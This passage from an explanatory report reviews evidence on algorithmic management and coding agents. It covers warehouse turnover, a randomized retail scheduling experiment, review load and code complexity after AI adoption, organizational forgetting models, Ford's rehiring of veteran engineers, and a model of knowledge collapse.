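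The cause was turnover at Amazon's warehouses, where 123 people left for every 100 jobs in 2019 and 159 in 2020. The figures for all American transportation and warehousing were 46 and 59. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 jobs and 20,000 people nearby who would take one. If nobody moves in and nobody comes back, the warehouse will run out of new people to hire in under 13 years at Amazon's 2020 rate, and in about 34 years at the industry's. A monthly report of positions filled and items picked per hour could show no sign of the problem until the last few years before that happens.

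The discipline that Kellogg and colleagues describe depends on this supply of workers, since an employer can threaten to replace people only while replacements are available. A former manager in Phoenix told Del Rey that the company became so worried about losing workers that it stopped enforcing its own rules, and that it was "almost impossible to get fired".

The forecast is weaker evidence on algorithmic management than on turnover. Former employees who had moved to other companies rated Amazon worse on the demands of the work and on the length and timing of shifts, and the researchers did not separate the effect of monitoring from the effects of other working conditions. Amazon declined to comment to Recode, but a spokesman later said that the company writes many draft documents to test assumptions, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon Could Run Out Of Workers In Next Two Years* (2022).

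Amazon did not run out of workers. In its reply to the Senate report, it said it had more than 800,000 front-line workers in the US. But the forecast of a shortage assumed business as usual, and by late 2021 the company had already raised average starting pay to more than $18 an hour. The researchers had estimated that raising the company's minimum wage by $1.50 would let it keep hiring for three more years, and that returning to 2019 turnover would do the same. Without knowing what would have happened at the old wages, nobody can tell whether the warning was wrong or whether Amazon heeded it.

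### The Gap scheduling experiment

A randomized experiment at the clothing retailer Gap provides the counterfactual that the Amazon evidence lacks. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, studied 28 stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas for nine months, from November 2015 to August 2016. They randomly assigned 19 stores to new scheduling practices and used the other nine for comparison. They randomized by store rather than by employee because everyone in a store shares one schedule.

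Retail employees' shifts often change from day to day and week to week. In the 19 stores, managers fixed the start and end times of shifts and gave staff the same shifts each week where they could. They also guaranteed some part-time employees a minimum number of hours, and employees could swap shifts through an app.

In the later, full analysis, sales rose by 3.3% and the use of labor fell by 1.8%, so sales per hour of labor rose by 5.1%. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity*, which summarizes that analysis, attributes the labor savings to greater effort and less lateness. The analysis counts every store in its randomly assigned group, regardless of how closely its manager followed the plan. This avoids overstating the effect if better-run stores were more likely to follow the plan.

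The first announcement, a University of Chicago release (Bauld, 2018), reported a more favorable result, a 7% increase in median sales. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Stable work hours for U.S. workers are a hidden source of profits* changed this to a 7% rise in profits. It also reports that the 19 stores took in an additional $2.9 million over 35 weeks, mostly because a larger share of visitors bought something and customers spent more per visit.

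The old schedules were losing money, but nobody had noticed because retailers commonly judge a store's manager by how closely labor hours match a forecast of how busy the store will be. A manager who sends two people home on a quiet afternoon scores well. The metric counts the wages saved, but not the customer who leaves because nobody could find the right size, or the employee who arrives late because the shift changed again.

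Suppose 100 people visit a store on a Saturday morning and 20 would buy something if enough experienced staff were there. With too few staff, only 17 do, and the store has no record of the three lost sales. If the software forecasts demand from past sales, it will predict 17 purchases for the following Saturday and schedule fewer staff hours. The store's hours will match the forecast every week, even as it loses 15% of its possible sales. Software that counts visitors instead of sales would keep the forecast from shrinking, but the manager's score would still leave out the lost purchases.

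*Research: When Retail Workers Have Stable Schedules, Sales And Productivity Go Up*, an extract published by MR Magazine, notes that earlier studies had found for more than a decade that retailers employ too few people at peak hours. As long as all the company's stores scheduled in the same way, comparing them would not have revealed the harm from unstable schedules, so the company had to deliberately change scheduling at some of them.

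The stores in the experiment adopted several changes together, so the results cannot show which mattered most. Nine months is long enough to measure sales, but probably too short to measure the full value of keeping experienced staff. The experiment also compared two ways of scheduling rather than software with human judgment, and a store could use the same software to produce stable shifts.

### What managers report, and where the software helped

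Algorithmic management is no longer unusual. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports on a survey of employers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. More than 6,000 mid-level managers responded, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD.

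The survey covered 15 uses of software, from allocating shifts and tracking work speed to setting targets and sanctioning poor performance. The OECD groups them into instruction, monitoring and evaluation. New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work*, an article for a general audience, reports that 90% of companies in the United States and 79% in the European countries surveyed use such tools. But tools that evaluate workers are very common only in the United States, so a typical European company in the survey may have little in common with an Amazon warehouse.

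Managers said that the tools often improved their decisions and made their own jobs more satisfying. Their three main worries were unclear accountability, difficulty following the tools' logic, and poor protection of workers' health. The worries are more persuasive than the praise, because people who benefit from a tool have little reason to invent problems with it. A manager who cannot follow a tool's logic will also struggle to judge whether its advice was right. The survey measured managers' perceptions, not outcomes for companies or workers.

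Kellogg and colleagues describe a better-measured success at Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit whose volunteer counselors answer text messages from people in distress. Its software searched past messages for signs of danger, and the word "ibuprofen" turned out to be 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency help. Moving messages with such signs to the front of the queue cut the wait for people at high risk from 120 seconds to 39. Waiting time is a task metric, but here it comes close to measuring whether the organization achieves its purpose, since a person who has taken an overdose may not be able to wait. A fuller evaluation would also measure how much longer everyone else waited.

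Software that directs workers and times them to the second can apparently also protect them, if its designers give it that goal. Amazon says that its algorithms now send pickers to items stored between mid-thigh and shoulder height, reducing the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. These are the company's own figures, and they measure strain, not injuries.

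Kellogg and colleagues caution that the research they reviewed often has no counterfactual, so it cannot show whether algorithmic management is better or worse than what it replaced. A human supervisor may also be unfair or push people too hard.

### From directing people to doing their work

Amazon's figures on injury and turnover do not predict what will happen when an agent takes over a task, because agents do not get injured or quit. A machine that did all the picking would end picking injuries. The warehouse evidence is also of little help in predicting deskilling through lack of practice. A picker under algorithmic management still picks more than 2,000 items a shift, whereas a claims handler may rarely settle a routine claim once an agent does that work.

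Amazon's storage system is a partial exception. Kellogg and colleagues recount that its software put items wherever there was room instead of keeping similar products together. Workers could no longer use their own knowledge to find things, and when the system broke down they had no way to find them. They still moved the goods, but the software had taken over the mental work of keeping track of them. Agents take over much more mental work of this kind, so they could cause a larger loss of process resilience.

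The lessons about measurement transfer more easily to AI agents because they do not depend on who or what does the work. A company that introduces an agent in every office on the same day will have no offices without it for comparison, the same problem Gap had before its experiment. A company will repeat Elderwand's mistake if it judges an agent by closed tickets and disruption to service during a six-week pilot when its real concern is whether staff can still handle a difficult case two years later.

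The evidence on people applies more directly when agents and employees work together, since an agent that assigns work to people is a form of algorithmic management. Suppose the claims agent sends a handler one proposed refusal a minute to approve, and the software times each approval and ranks handlers by speed. A handler who opens the policy, rereads the policyholder's letter and questions the agent's reasoning will be among the slowest in the office. The insurer can name a person who approved every refusal, but that person ranks higher by checking too little to be able to explain it.

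## Software teams followed for months after adopting AI agents

An approval on record does not show how closely anyone checked the work. Most offices cannot find out, but software teams often can, because their systems store every change to a program with its author, date, reviewer and review comments, and show whether someone later undid it. Researchers can use these records to reconstruct how a team worked before it adopted an agent and to follow it for months afterward.

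Many of these studies count pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer or an agent proposes for a shared codebase. Colleagues can comment on a pull request, ask for changes or approve it, and someone then merges it into the product. If it causes trouble, the team can revert, or undo, it.

### A company that set out to double its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. It paid for the AI tools and set no limit on their use. Developers first used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and later mostly Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records on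 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests over the 28 months from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers who were active in both periods went from 22.9 to 49.3, so changes in staff do not explain the increase.

AI may not have caused all of this. Early adopters had opened far more pull requests than their colleagues even before they used AI, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect. He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI had not changed. Under this difference-in-differences design, if the email had led everyone to split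 their work into smaller pieces, raising every count by 10%, that 10% would cancel out. The analysis covered the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 451 used AI at some point and 113 had no recorded use.

By this method, a developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and kept rising with further use, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level at April 2026 levels of use. The date of the email made little difference. Most of the total gain comes from the part that grows with use. He and colleagues treat that part only as an association, since productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code.

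Two stricter methods, which compare each adopter only with people who had not yet started, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods may well understate the effect, because by early 2026 almost nobody was left to compare with, and 36 of the 113 supposed non-users had opened pull requests that the company labeled as AI-authored. METR (2026) ran into a similar shortage when so many developers declined to work without AI that it judged the data from its latest speed experiment unreliable. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09, depending on how much of the general rise in early 2026 was due to AI, but the stricter estimates suggest that 1.5 is not a firm lower limit.

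Engineers are unlikely to have doubled their pull request count simply by splitting the same work into smaller pieces to raise the KPI. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. None of this shows that the added code was worth having. AI tools may write more lines for the same job, and the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

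Merging a pull request is also only one step toward producing software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It estimates that adopting every generation of AI tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but the number of projects a developer worked on by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in later stages to work that still depends on people, such as review.

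### Review load and silent approvals

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

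The percentages alone are a little misleading because the total grew so much. The table applies them to a team that used to open 100 pull requests a month and now opens 310.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers in this example comment on more pull requests than they used to, but the number of pull requests that go through without a written human comment has quadrupled, from 61 to 245.

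He et al. call an approval without a comment a silent approval. A reviewer may read a sound change closely and have nothing to add, so a silent approval is not necessarily careless. At this company, however, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. If reviewers had read everything as closely as before, their comments should have increased with the load, unless the code had become much better. The simpler explanation is that they had time for about three careful reviews a month and approved the rest more quickly.

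The usual measure of speed would also have hidden this. The 90th percentile of time from first commit to merge rose during 2025, peaked at about 66 hours, and then fell. For pull requests on which a person had commented, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Careful review was still slower than before, but the company was sending a smaller share of its code through it.

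Automated review has become common elsewhere as well. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, a 2026 study of 207 projects, found that AI agents took part in reviewing an average of 36% of pull requests once they became available. But human review does not necessarily decline. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in the open-source projects it covers, the share of agents' pull requests that went through with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for pull requests by people. These figures don't measure how thorough the reviews were. Still, these projects moved in the opposite direction from the company, which had a public target for output and none for review.

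### What the flat revert rate shows

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverted fell slightly as human review declined, and a developer's own share did not rise after they adopted AI. If people had been catching serious defects that automated reviewers miss, reverts should have jumped. The lack of a jump is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it leaves open the possibility that much of the old human review did little to detect defects.

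The number of reverts can grow even when their share of pull requests is flat or falling. He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.8 and reverts by 1.4. A customer who suffers from faulty changes would notice the increase in reverts. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, but without the company's list of reported defects, nobody can tell whether those fixes addressed old problems or new ones. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

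Reverts also depend on someone noticing a problem soon and tracing it to a particular change. They are a poor measure of whether code that works today will be hard to change in two years, and the study has no data on outages. Review is also meant to spread knowledge of the code among colleagues, which revert rates don't measure.

Results from open source vary with the agent. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared reverts in the 90 days after teams merged pull requests from five agents and from people. Reverts followed 11.5% of the human pull requests, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin, an agent designed to work with little supervision. The other three agents did not differ significantly from people. Kraishan counted reverts that touched the file each pull request had changed most, so some of them may have undone other work. Developers may also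 have given Codex easier tasks. The data end in July 2025, but they are a reason not to treat code from different agents as a single category.

Other researchers have reached conflicting answers about how long agents' code lasts before someone changes it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, show that the result can depend on the method. They tracked 854,139 lines in 215 projects and analyzed them in dozens of ways. When they treated each line as independent, teams changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. But lines often change together, since one commit can rewrite hundreds of them. After the researchers allowed for this within each project, only 3 of the 22 analyses showed a difference, no more than randomly shuffled labels would produce. Code from supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended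 to last longer than human code. That is hard to interpret, since a team may leave code alone because it works or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

### Cursor in 806 open-source projects

Reverts and survival times describe individual changes. The complexity of a codebase is a stock, like the number of capable handlers in the claims office, and researchers can measure it every month. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) did so for 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor and 1,380 comparison projects that did not. The researchers dated each adoption by the first Cursor settings file in the project's history. They chose comparison projects that used the same programming language and had been growing or shrinking similarly.

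In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from static analysis, an automated scan for likely bugs, security holes and poor structure, rose by 30%. Code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by 41%, and both of these increases lasted.

Programmers call the future cost of such problems technical debt. Ward Cunningham coined the term in 1992, according to *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), comparing the extra work that not-quite-right code adds to every later change to interest on a loan. Complexity debt is the part of this cost that comes from hard-to-follow code. In the Cursor study, He and colleagues found that projects whose complexity or warnings increased added fewer lines of code the following month.

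He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have had to increase about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel the gain in speed, so their estimates do not support blaming technical debt for its disappearance. They think it more likely that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less. Output remained higher in months when a project's developers were still editing their Cursor settings. Differences in continued use may also explain why the company's gains grew while those of the open-source projects vanished. Volunteers can stop using a tool whenever they like, whereas the company's engineers had a target, unlimited use and, by the end, much better models.

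Much of the added debt also came from the projects having more code. In a second analysis that accounted for the growth of each codebase, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%. A team that wrote the same amount of code by hand would probably have ended up with most of the same problems, but later.

These results come from an early generation of agents. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and the measurements end in August 2025. At first, Cursor could edit several files at a developer's request. Its agent mode arrived in November 2024 and became the default in February 2025. The projects were also mostly small, with a median of three contributors, and many had no dedicated code reviewer.

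### When the measure of quality is a ratio

Measuring problems per line of code, which adjusts for growth, can make a codebase look healthier than it is. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, compared 74 Java projects that adopted coding agents with 77 that showed no sign of them. They counted architectural smells, which are flaws in how the parts of a program depend on one another, such as three components that depend on each other in a circle. After adoption, smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but the number of smells hardly changed while the amount of code grew by 12.8%.

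So much new code brought no clear increase in structural flaws, at least over six months, which is fairly good news even though the agents had not repaired anything. Other studies find that complexity rises within individual files, but this rise may not spread to the design of the whole program, or it may take longer to do so.

### A controlled test of maintainability

All of these comparisons rely on teams that chose their own tools. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether code written with an AI assistant is harder for other developers to change. Nearly all of the 151 participants were professional developers. In the first phase, some participants added a feature to a web application with an AI assistant and others without one. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

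Developers who used AI in the first phase finished 30.7% faster at the median, with no detectable harm to the newcomers' work. The newcomers took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the solution they received had been written with AI.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than the repository studies provide, but it is narrower in scope because each newcomer extended one small piece of work once. The kind of debt measured in the Cursor study builds up over months, as a project takes in more code than its developers can tidy. Borg and colleagues also ran the experiment in late 2024, when participants mostly used assistants that completed lines or answered questions. They name excess code and developers' loss of understanding as risks for later studies to examine. Together with the 9% figure from the Cursor projects, their result suggests that the danger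 comes more from how much AI-assisted code a team accepts than from any single piece of it.

### Autonomous agents and complexity debt

Later agents open pull requests themselves instead of working alongside a developer in an editor. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu studied open-source projects that had received at least ten pull requests from such agents in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026). Most of the projects adopted the agents in spring and summer 2025. The researchers separated 401 projects in which an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that had already used an AI code editor.

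In the projects new to AI, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%, and much of the increase lasted for the six months of the study. In the projects that already used an AI editor, neither figure changed significantly on average, and both appeared to be falling by the sixth month. Complexity rose by 35% in the projects new to AI and by 43% in the others, which therefore took on complexity debt without a lasting gain in speed. Warnings rose by 18% and 19% respectively, though the second figure is statistically uncertain.

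One reason may be that they were busier and more popular, so a change had to satisfy more people before it could go in. The company's results show a similar pattern. Its developers' output rose by 44% in codebases started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Agents seem to help least where a change must fit in with years of earlier decisions.

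In the projects with an AI editor, complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so the agents cannot have caused all of the increase. That group also had only 73 comparison projects. The studies of the company, of Cursor and of autonomous agents broadly agree that AI leads to more code, but they are not independent because they share several authors and much of their method.

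### Whether team practice lowers the cost

Averages hide large differences between teams. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that in public projects, about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests take to resolve is between projects rather than within them. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined whether one visible practice, storing written instructions for agents alongside the code, explains some of the difference in quality. Many teams do this, with instructions such as "never use magic numbers" (unexplained constants) or a list of checks to run before finishing. Some also define specialized agents or reusable commands.

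They reanalyzed the projects from the study of autonomous agents, separating those that had stored any such configuration files by November 2025 from those that had not. The table shows the estimated changes after adoption in projects where an agent was the first AI tool.

| Outcome | No configuration files | Configuration files |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |
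| Static-analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Code complexity | +53% | +27% |

Projects with configuration files added a lot of code, but their complexity rose by only half as much. If the files caused the difference, teams could limit complexity with little effort by writing a few pages of text. The files might work by holding every agent to the same conventions, including ones that experienced developers knew but had never written down.

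The timing makes that explanation doubtful. Among these projects, only 3.8% of those with configuration files had stored one before the month the agent arrived. Careful teams may simply have been more likely to write the files, and they may also test more, review more strictly or pay for better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues therefore present the result as a hypothesis. The gap in complexity could also be due to chance. Based on their published standard errors, and treating the two groups as independent, the gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, and researchers usually look for a ratio of about two.

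Teams also seem not to maintain these files. In a separate sample of 441 company codebases, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that developers had never modified 73.8% of the configuration files after first storing them. Instructions from an agent's first week may be of little use once the codebase has doubled in size. A company with many teams could test whether rules affect complexity by giving a set of them to a randomly chosen half of its teams before their agents start work, then comparing the two halves a year later.

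## How organizations lose or keep institutional knowledge

A configuration file is an attempt to write down what a team's experienced developers know. Organizations keep institutional knowledge in records like this, in people's memories, and in routines, which are the ways a group has learned to work together. In the claims office, a routine might be a Monday meeting where handlers discuss the previous week's strangest claims and trainees hear about the roofing firm that overbills after hailstorms.

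Besides reducing handlers' practice, an agent can cause the company to lose this knowledge in ways that nobody intends. The company may stop hiring trainees because the agent now does the work they used to do. If the agent also settles the strange claims, handlers have little to discuss at the Monday meeting and the manager cancels it. Records can become more numerous but less useful, since an entry such as "refused, code 14" doesn't include the reason for the refusal. Experienced handlers may also quit because approving the agent's proposals bores them, or a manager may let them go, thinking the agent has replaced them.

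### A model of forgetting

Linda Argote, Dennis Epple, Eric Darr and their coauthors treated an organization's knowledge as a stock that experience adds to and time wears away:

K(t) = λ × K(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock of knowledge in month t, and q(t) is the experience people gain during that month. λ is the share of the previous month's stock that is still useful, so an organization with a λ of 1 forgets nothing. Nobody can observe K directly, so researchers count what an organization has produced, assume that its productivity depends on K, and look for the value of λ that best fits its costs.

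Suppose a team at the insurer settles 100 disputed claims a month and has a λ of 0.95. Its stock levels off at 2,000, where the 5% it loses each month equals the 100 claims' worth it gains. An agent then takes over 80 of the 100 claims each month. The table shows how the team's stock changes, and how that would differ if the team forgot faster or more slowly.

| Months since deployment | Stock, λ = 0.95 | Share left, λ = 0.95 | Share left, λ = 0.80 | Share left, λ = 0.99 |
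|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1,772 | 89% | 61% | 98% |
| 12 | 1,265 | 63% | 25% | 91% |
| 24 | 867 | 43% | 20% | 83% |
| Settled | 400 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A three-month pilot would show little of this. If each doubling of the stock cuts the time a person needs for a disputed claim by 20%, the claims left to people would take 4% longer after three months, 16% longer after a year and 31% longer after two years. Evaluators would have only about 60 such claims from the pilot in which to detect the 4% increase.

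How quickly real organizations forget is uncertain. The best-known estimates come from American shipyards in the Second World War. According to the essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, Argote, Epple and Beckman concluded in 1990 that the yards lost 15% to 25% of their knowledge a month, which would leave 3% to 14% after a year. Thompson (2007) went back to the original records in the National Archives, allowed for changes in the mix of ships, and found much slower forgetting, possibly none. The essay puts Thompson's revised estimate at 3% to 6% a month, which includes the 5% in the example.

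Results from other industries are just as mixed. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores week by week for a year and a half and found that what the stores learned depreciated rapidly. But *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found virtually no depreciation in seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm. Part of the difference may be that an engineering firm keeps drawings and project files, while a pizza store probably keeps very little. The Minneapolis Fed reports that Kleiner and colleagues, who studied aircraft manufacturing, argue that more detailed data and a better model of production can explain much of what earlier researchers attributed to forgetting. Because the results vary this much, an insurer cannot take its λ from the literature.

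The model also treats all claims as equally instructive. If the agent takes the 80 easiest claims and each of the other 20 teaches a handler as much as five ordinary ones, the stock does not fall. That might be true for an expert, but a trainee who has never settled an easy claim may learn little from a very hard one. The team can also learn by reviewing the agent's work. If it reviews all 80 of the agent's claims and learns a quarter as much from each as from settling one, it gains 40 claims' worth of experience a month, and its stock settles at 800 instead of 400.

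### When experienced people leave

A company's λ combines the loss from people forgetting with the loss from people leaving. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two using records of ambulance calls to injured patients in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. The records link each call to individual paramedics, so they could track each person's performance over time. They found that staff turnover accounted for about twice as much of the companies' forgetting as skill loss among paramedics who stayed.

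In their version of the model, λ applies only to people who stay, and a second number, γ, is the share of a former employee's experience that remains useful to the company from one period to the next. If newcomers' recent experience is worth as much as anyone else's, the share of forgetting due to turnover is

(λ − γ) / (1 − γ)

With a λ of 0.95 and a γ of 0.85, turnover causes two-thirds of the loss, as it did in Mississippi. If an agent helped departing handlers write down what they know, and this raised γ to 0.90, the loss from turnover would halve. David and Brachet argue that missing records worsen both kinds of forgetting, because those who stay cannot refresh their memories and newcomers have nothing to consult. On their figures, a company that has just installed an agent should worry more about resignations than about employees getting out of practice.

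### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026, Ford said it had underestimated its most experienced people. Over three years, it had hired 350 veteran engineers to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that were not working well (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*). Some had worked at Ford before, and others came from its suppliers. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly expected that giving its design requirements to an AI system would produce a high-quality product. Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* reports that many veterans had left before anyone could use their knowledge to improve the tools.

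Design requirements specify what a part must do, but often omit how earlier versions of it failed. Ford responded by restoring both veteran staff and a review routine. Ford (2026) says that the veterans, roughly 300 in vehicle engineering, have no daily production duties and run mandatory weekly reviews to find likely failures before a design reaches the factory. Ford still uses AI, with more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants that check details such as hose connections and alert the operator to faults.

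Some accounts of Ford's hiring of veteran engineers oversimplify what happened. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) says that Ford let its veteran engineers go and put 350 of them back on quality work in June. Ford, however, describes three years of hiring, partly from other companies, and Poon's published remarks say that veterans left but do not say that AI replaced them.

The same week, Ford came first among mainstream brands in the research firm JD Power's survey of new-car buyers, up from tenth a year earlier. It is impossible to say how much the veterans contributed to that rise, because Ford's account lists many other changes in those years, including the replacement of about two-thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply and manufacturing, earlier work with suppliers, and a new system of software testing. Ford's largest improvement was in infotainment, which it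 credits to software. New cars also improved across the industry that year, according to JD Power's *Connectivity Problems Hamper Major Improvements in New-Vehicle Quality* (2026). Ford's recalls, which reflect older designs, were still expensive.

Ford's case shows that a large company with extensive written requirements can lack knowledge that its former employees had, and may take years to notice. It doesn't show how common this is or how much Ford's AI tools contributed. Those tools also predate today's agents, which might have made better use of the same requirements.

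### Fewer junior posts

Ford could buy back experience because an earlier generation of engineers had acquired it. Whether a company can do the same in fifteen years depends on how many juniors it and its competitors hire now. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen) examined the payroll records of millions of American workers. Since generative AI became widely available, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 16% relative to other workers, while employment of older people in the same occupations has been stable. *Borrowed expertise* (Brookings, 2026) summarizes these results along with Hosseini and Lichtinger's study of 65 million workers at 280,000 companies. In that study, junior employment fell sharply at companies that adopted generative AI compared with those that did not, while senior employment hardly changed.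 The fall came mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

Neither study settles whether AI is the cause. Sorting people by occupation does not show whether their employers use AI, and many of the exposed jobs are in software, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Comparing adopters with non-adopters removes the effect of shocks that hit both, but companies that adopt AI early may also be reorganizing for other reasons. Some large adopters also plan to hire more entry-level workers. IBM's internal agent answers 94% of employees' questions to its human resources department, yet in February 2026 the company announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, Illingworth reports. This is only a plan so far, and it is not yet known what the new recruits will learn.

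An office that trains nobody will run short of experts whether the reason is AI or interest rates, though the cause matters when deciding what to blame on the agent. The Brookings article argues that senior judgment about a firm's clients and history comes from years of junior work there, so the firm cannot acquire it elsewhere. Ford's experience only partly supports this, because some of its veterans came from suppliers. But hiring from outside works only while other companies are still training people, and each company has a reason to leave the training to others.

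### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when everyone leaves the learning to someone else. In the model, good decisions need both general and context-specific knowledge. For a claims handler, general knowledge includes how roofs fail and what repairs cost, while context-specific knowledge is what happened to a particular roof. The model assumes that context-specific knowledge is worthless to someone with no general knowledge.

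A claims handler who investigates a claim learns mainly about that case, but also adds a little to what the whole community knows. The handler benefits from knowing about the case but gets almost none of the benefit of adding to shared knowledge, so even without AI, people learn less than would be best for everyone. When an AI agent supplies the answer about a case, it is sensible for each handler to investigate less, and handlers then add less to general knowledge.

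The stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision of the community's best estimate of a changing world. It develops as follows:

X next period = 1 / [Σ² + 1 / (X + C)]

C is the knowledge everyone's effort adds in the current period, and Σ² is how much the world changes before the next. New materials and repair methods make existing knowledge outdated, even if nobody forgets anything. In an invented example where Σ² is 0.1 and C is 5, the stock of knowledge settles at 5. If an agent causes contributions to fall by 90%, to 0.5, the stock settles at 2.

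The loss may continue, because people with less general knowledge also gain less from studying a case, so they make even less effort. Whether this feedback destroys the stock of knowledge depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, which economists call the elasticity of effort. A 10% lower reward reduces effort by 10% at an elasticity of 1 and by 34% at an elasticity of 4.

The critical elasticity in the model is 4. When the stock of general knowledge is already very small, maintaining half as much takes only a quarter of the effort. At an elasticity of 2, halving the stock halves people's effort, which is still more than maintenance requires, so knowledge recovers. At an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge disappears. If the elasticity is below 4, a more accurate agent lowers the stock but cannot eliminate it. If it is above 4, a community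 that starts with too little knowledge loses all of it, and once the agent is accurate enough, every community does. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse.

A more accurate agent can therefore leave people worse off in the long run. The paper proposes limiting the accuracy of agents' recommendations, and MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a version with a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap. An insurer is unlikely to buy a deliberately worse agent. A more practical option, based on the model, is to pool what people learn more effectively. In the model, people share knowledge only within their own "island", which could be a company or a profession, and larger islands always do better.

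Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. They expect it to be low where professional norms or curiosity keep people learning, and note that people may use the time an agent saves to work on harder problems, which would add to general knowledge. *Your LLM needs a grandmother* criticizes the model for having no overlapping generations, so older people in it never teach younger ones. Acemoglu and colleagues consider the case where AI itself produces new knowledge. Some knowledge then always survives, but their other conclusions hold unless the AI is a perfect substitute for human learning. That exception may matter more than it seemed to when the paper appeared in February 2026, given how much mathematics and science AI systems now produce.

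The evidence for the mechanism is partial. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same discussions may have moved to company wikis and private chats. A company may gain when a discussion moves from a public site to its own wiki, but a solution in an employee's private chat can disappear when the employee leaves.

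### AI investment that builds knowledge

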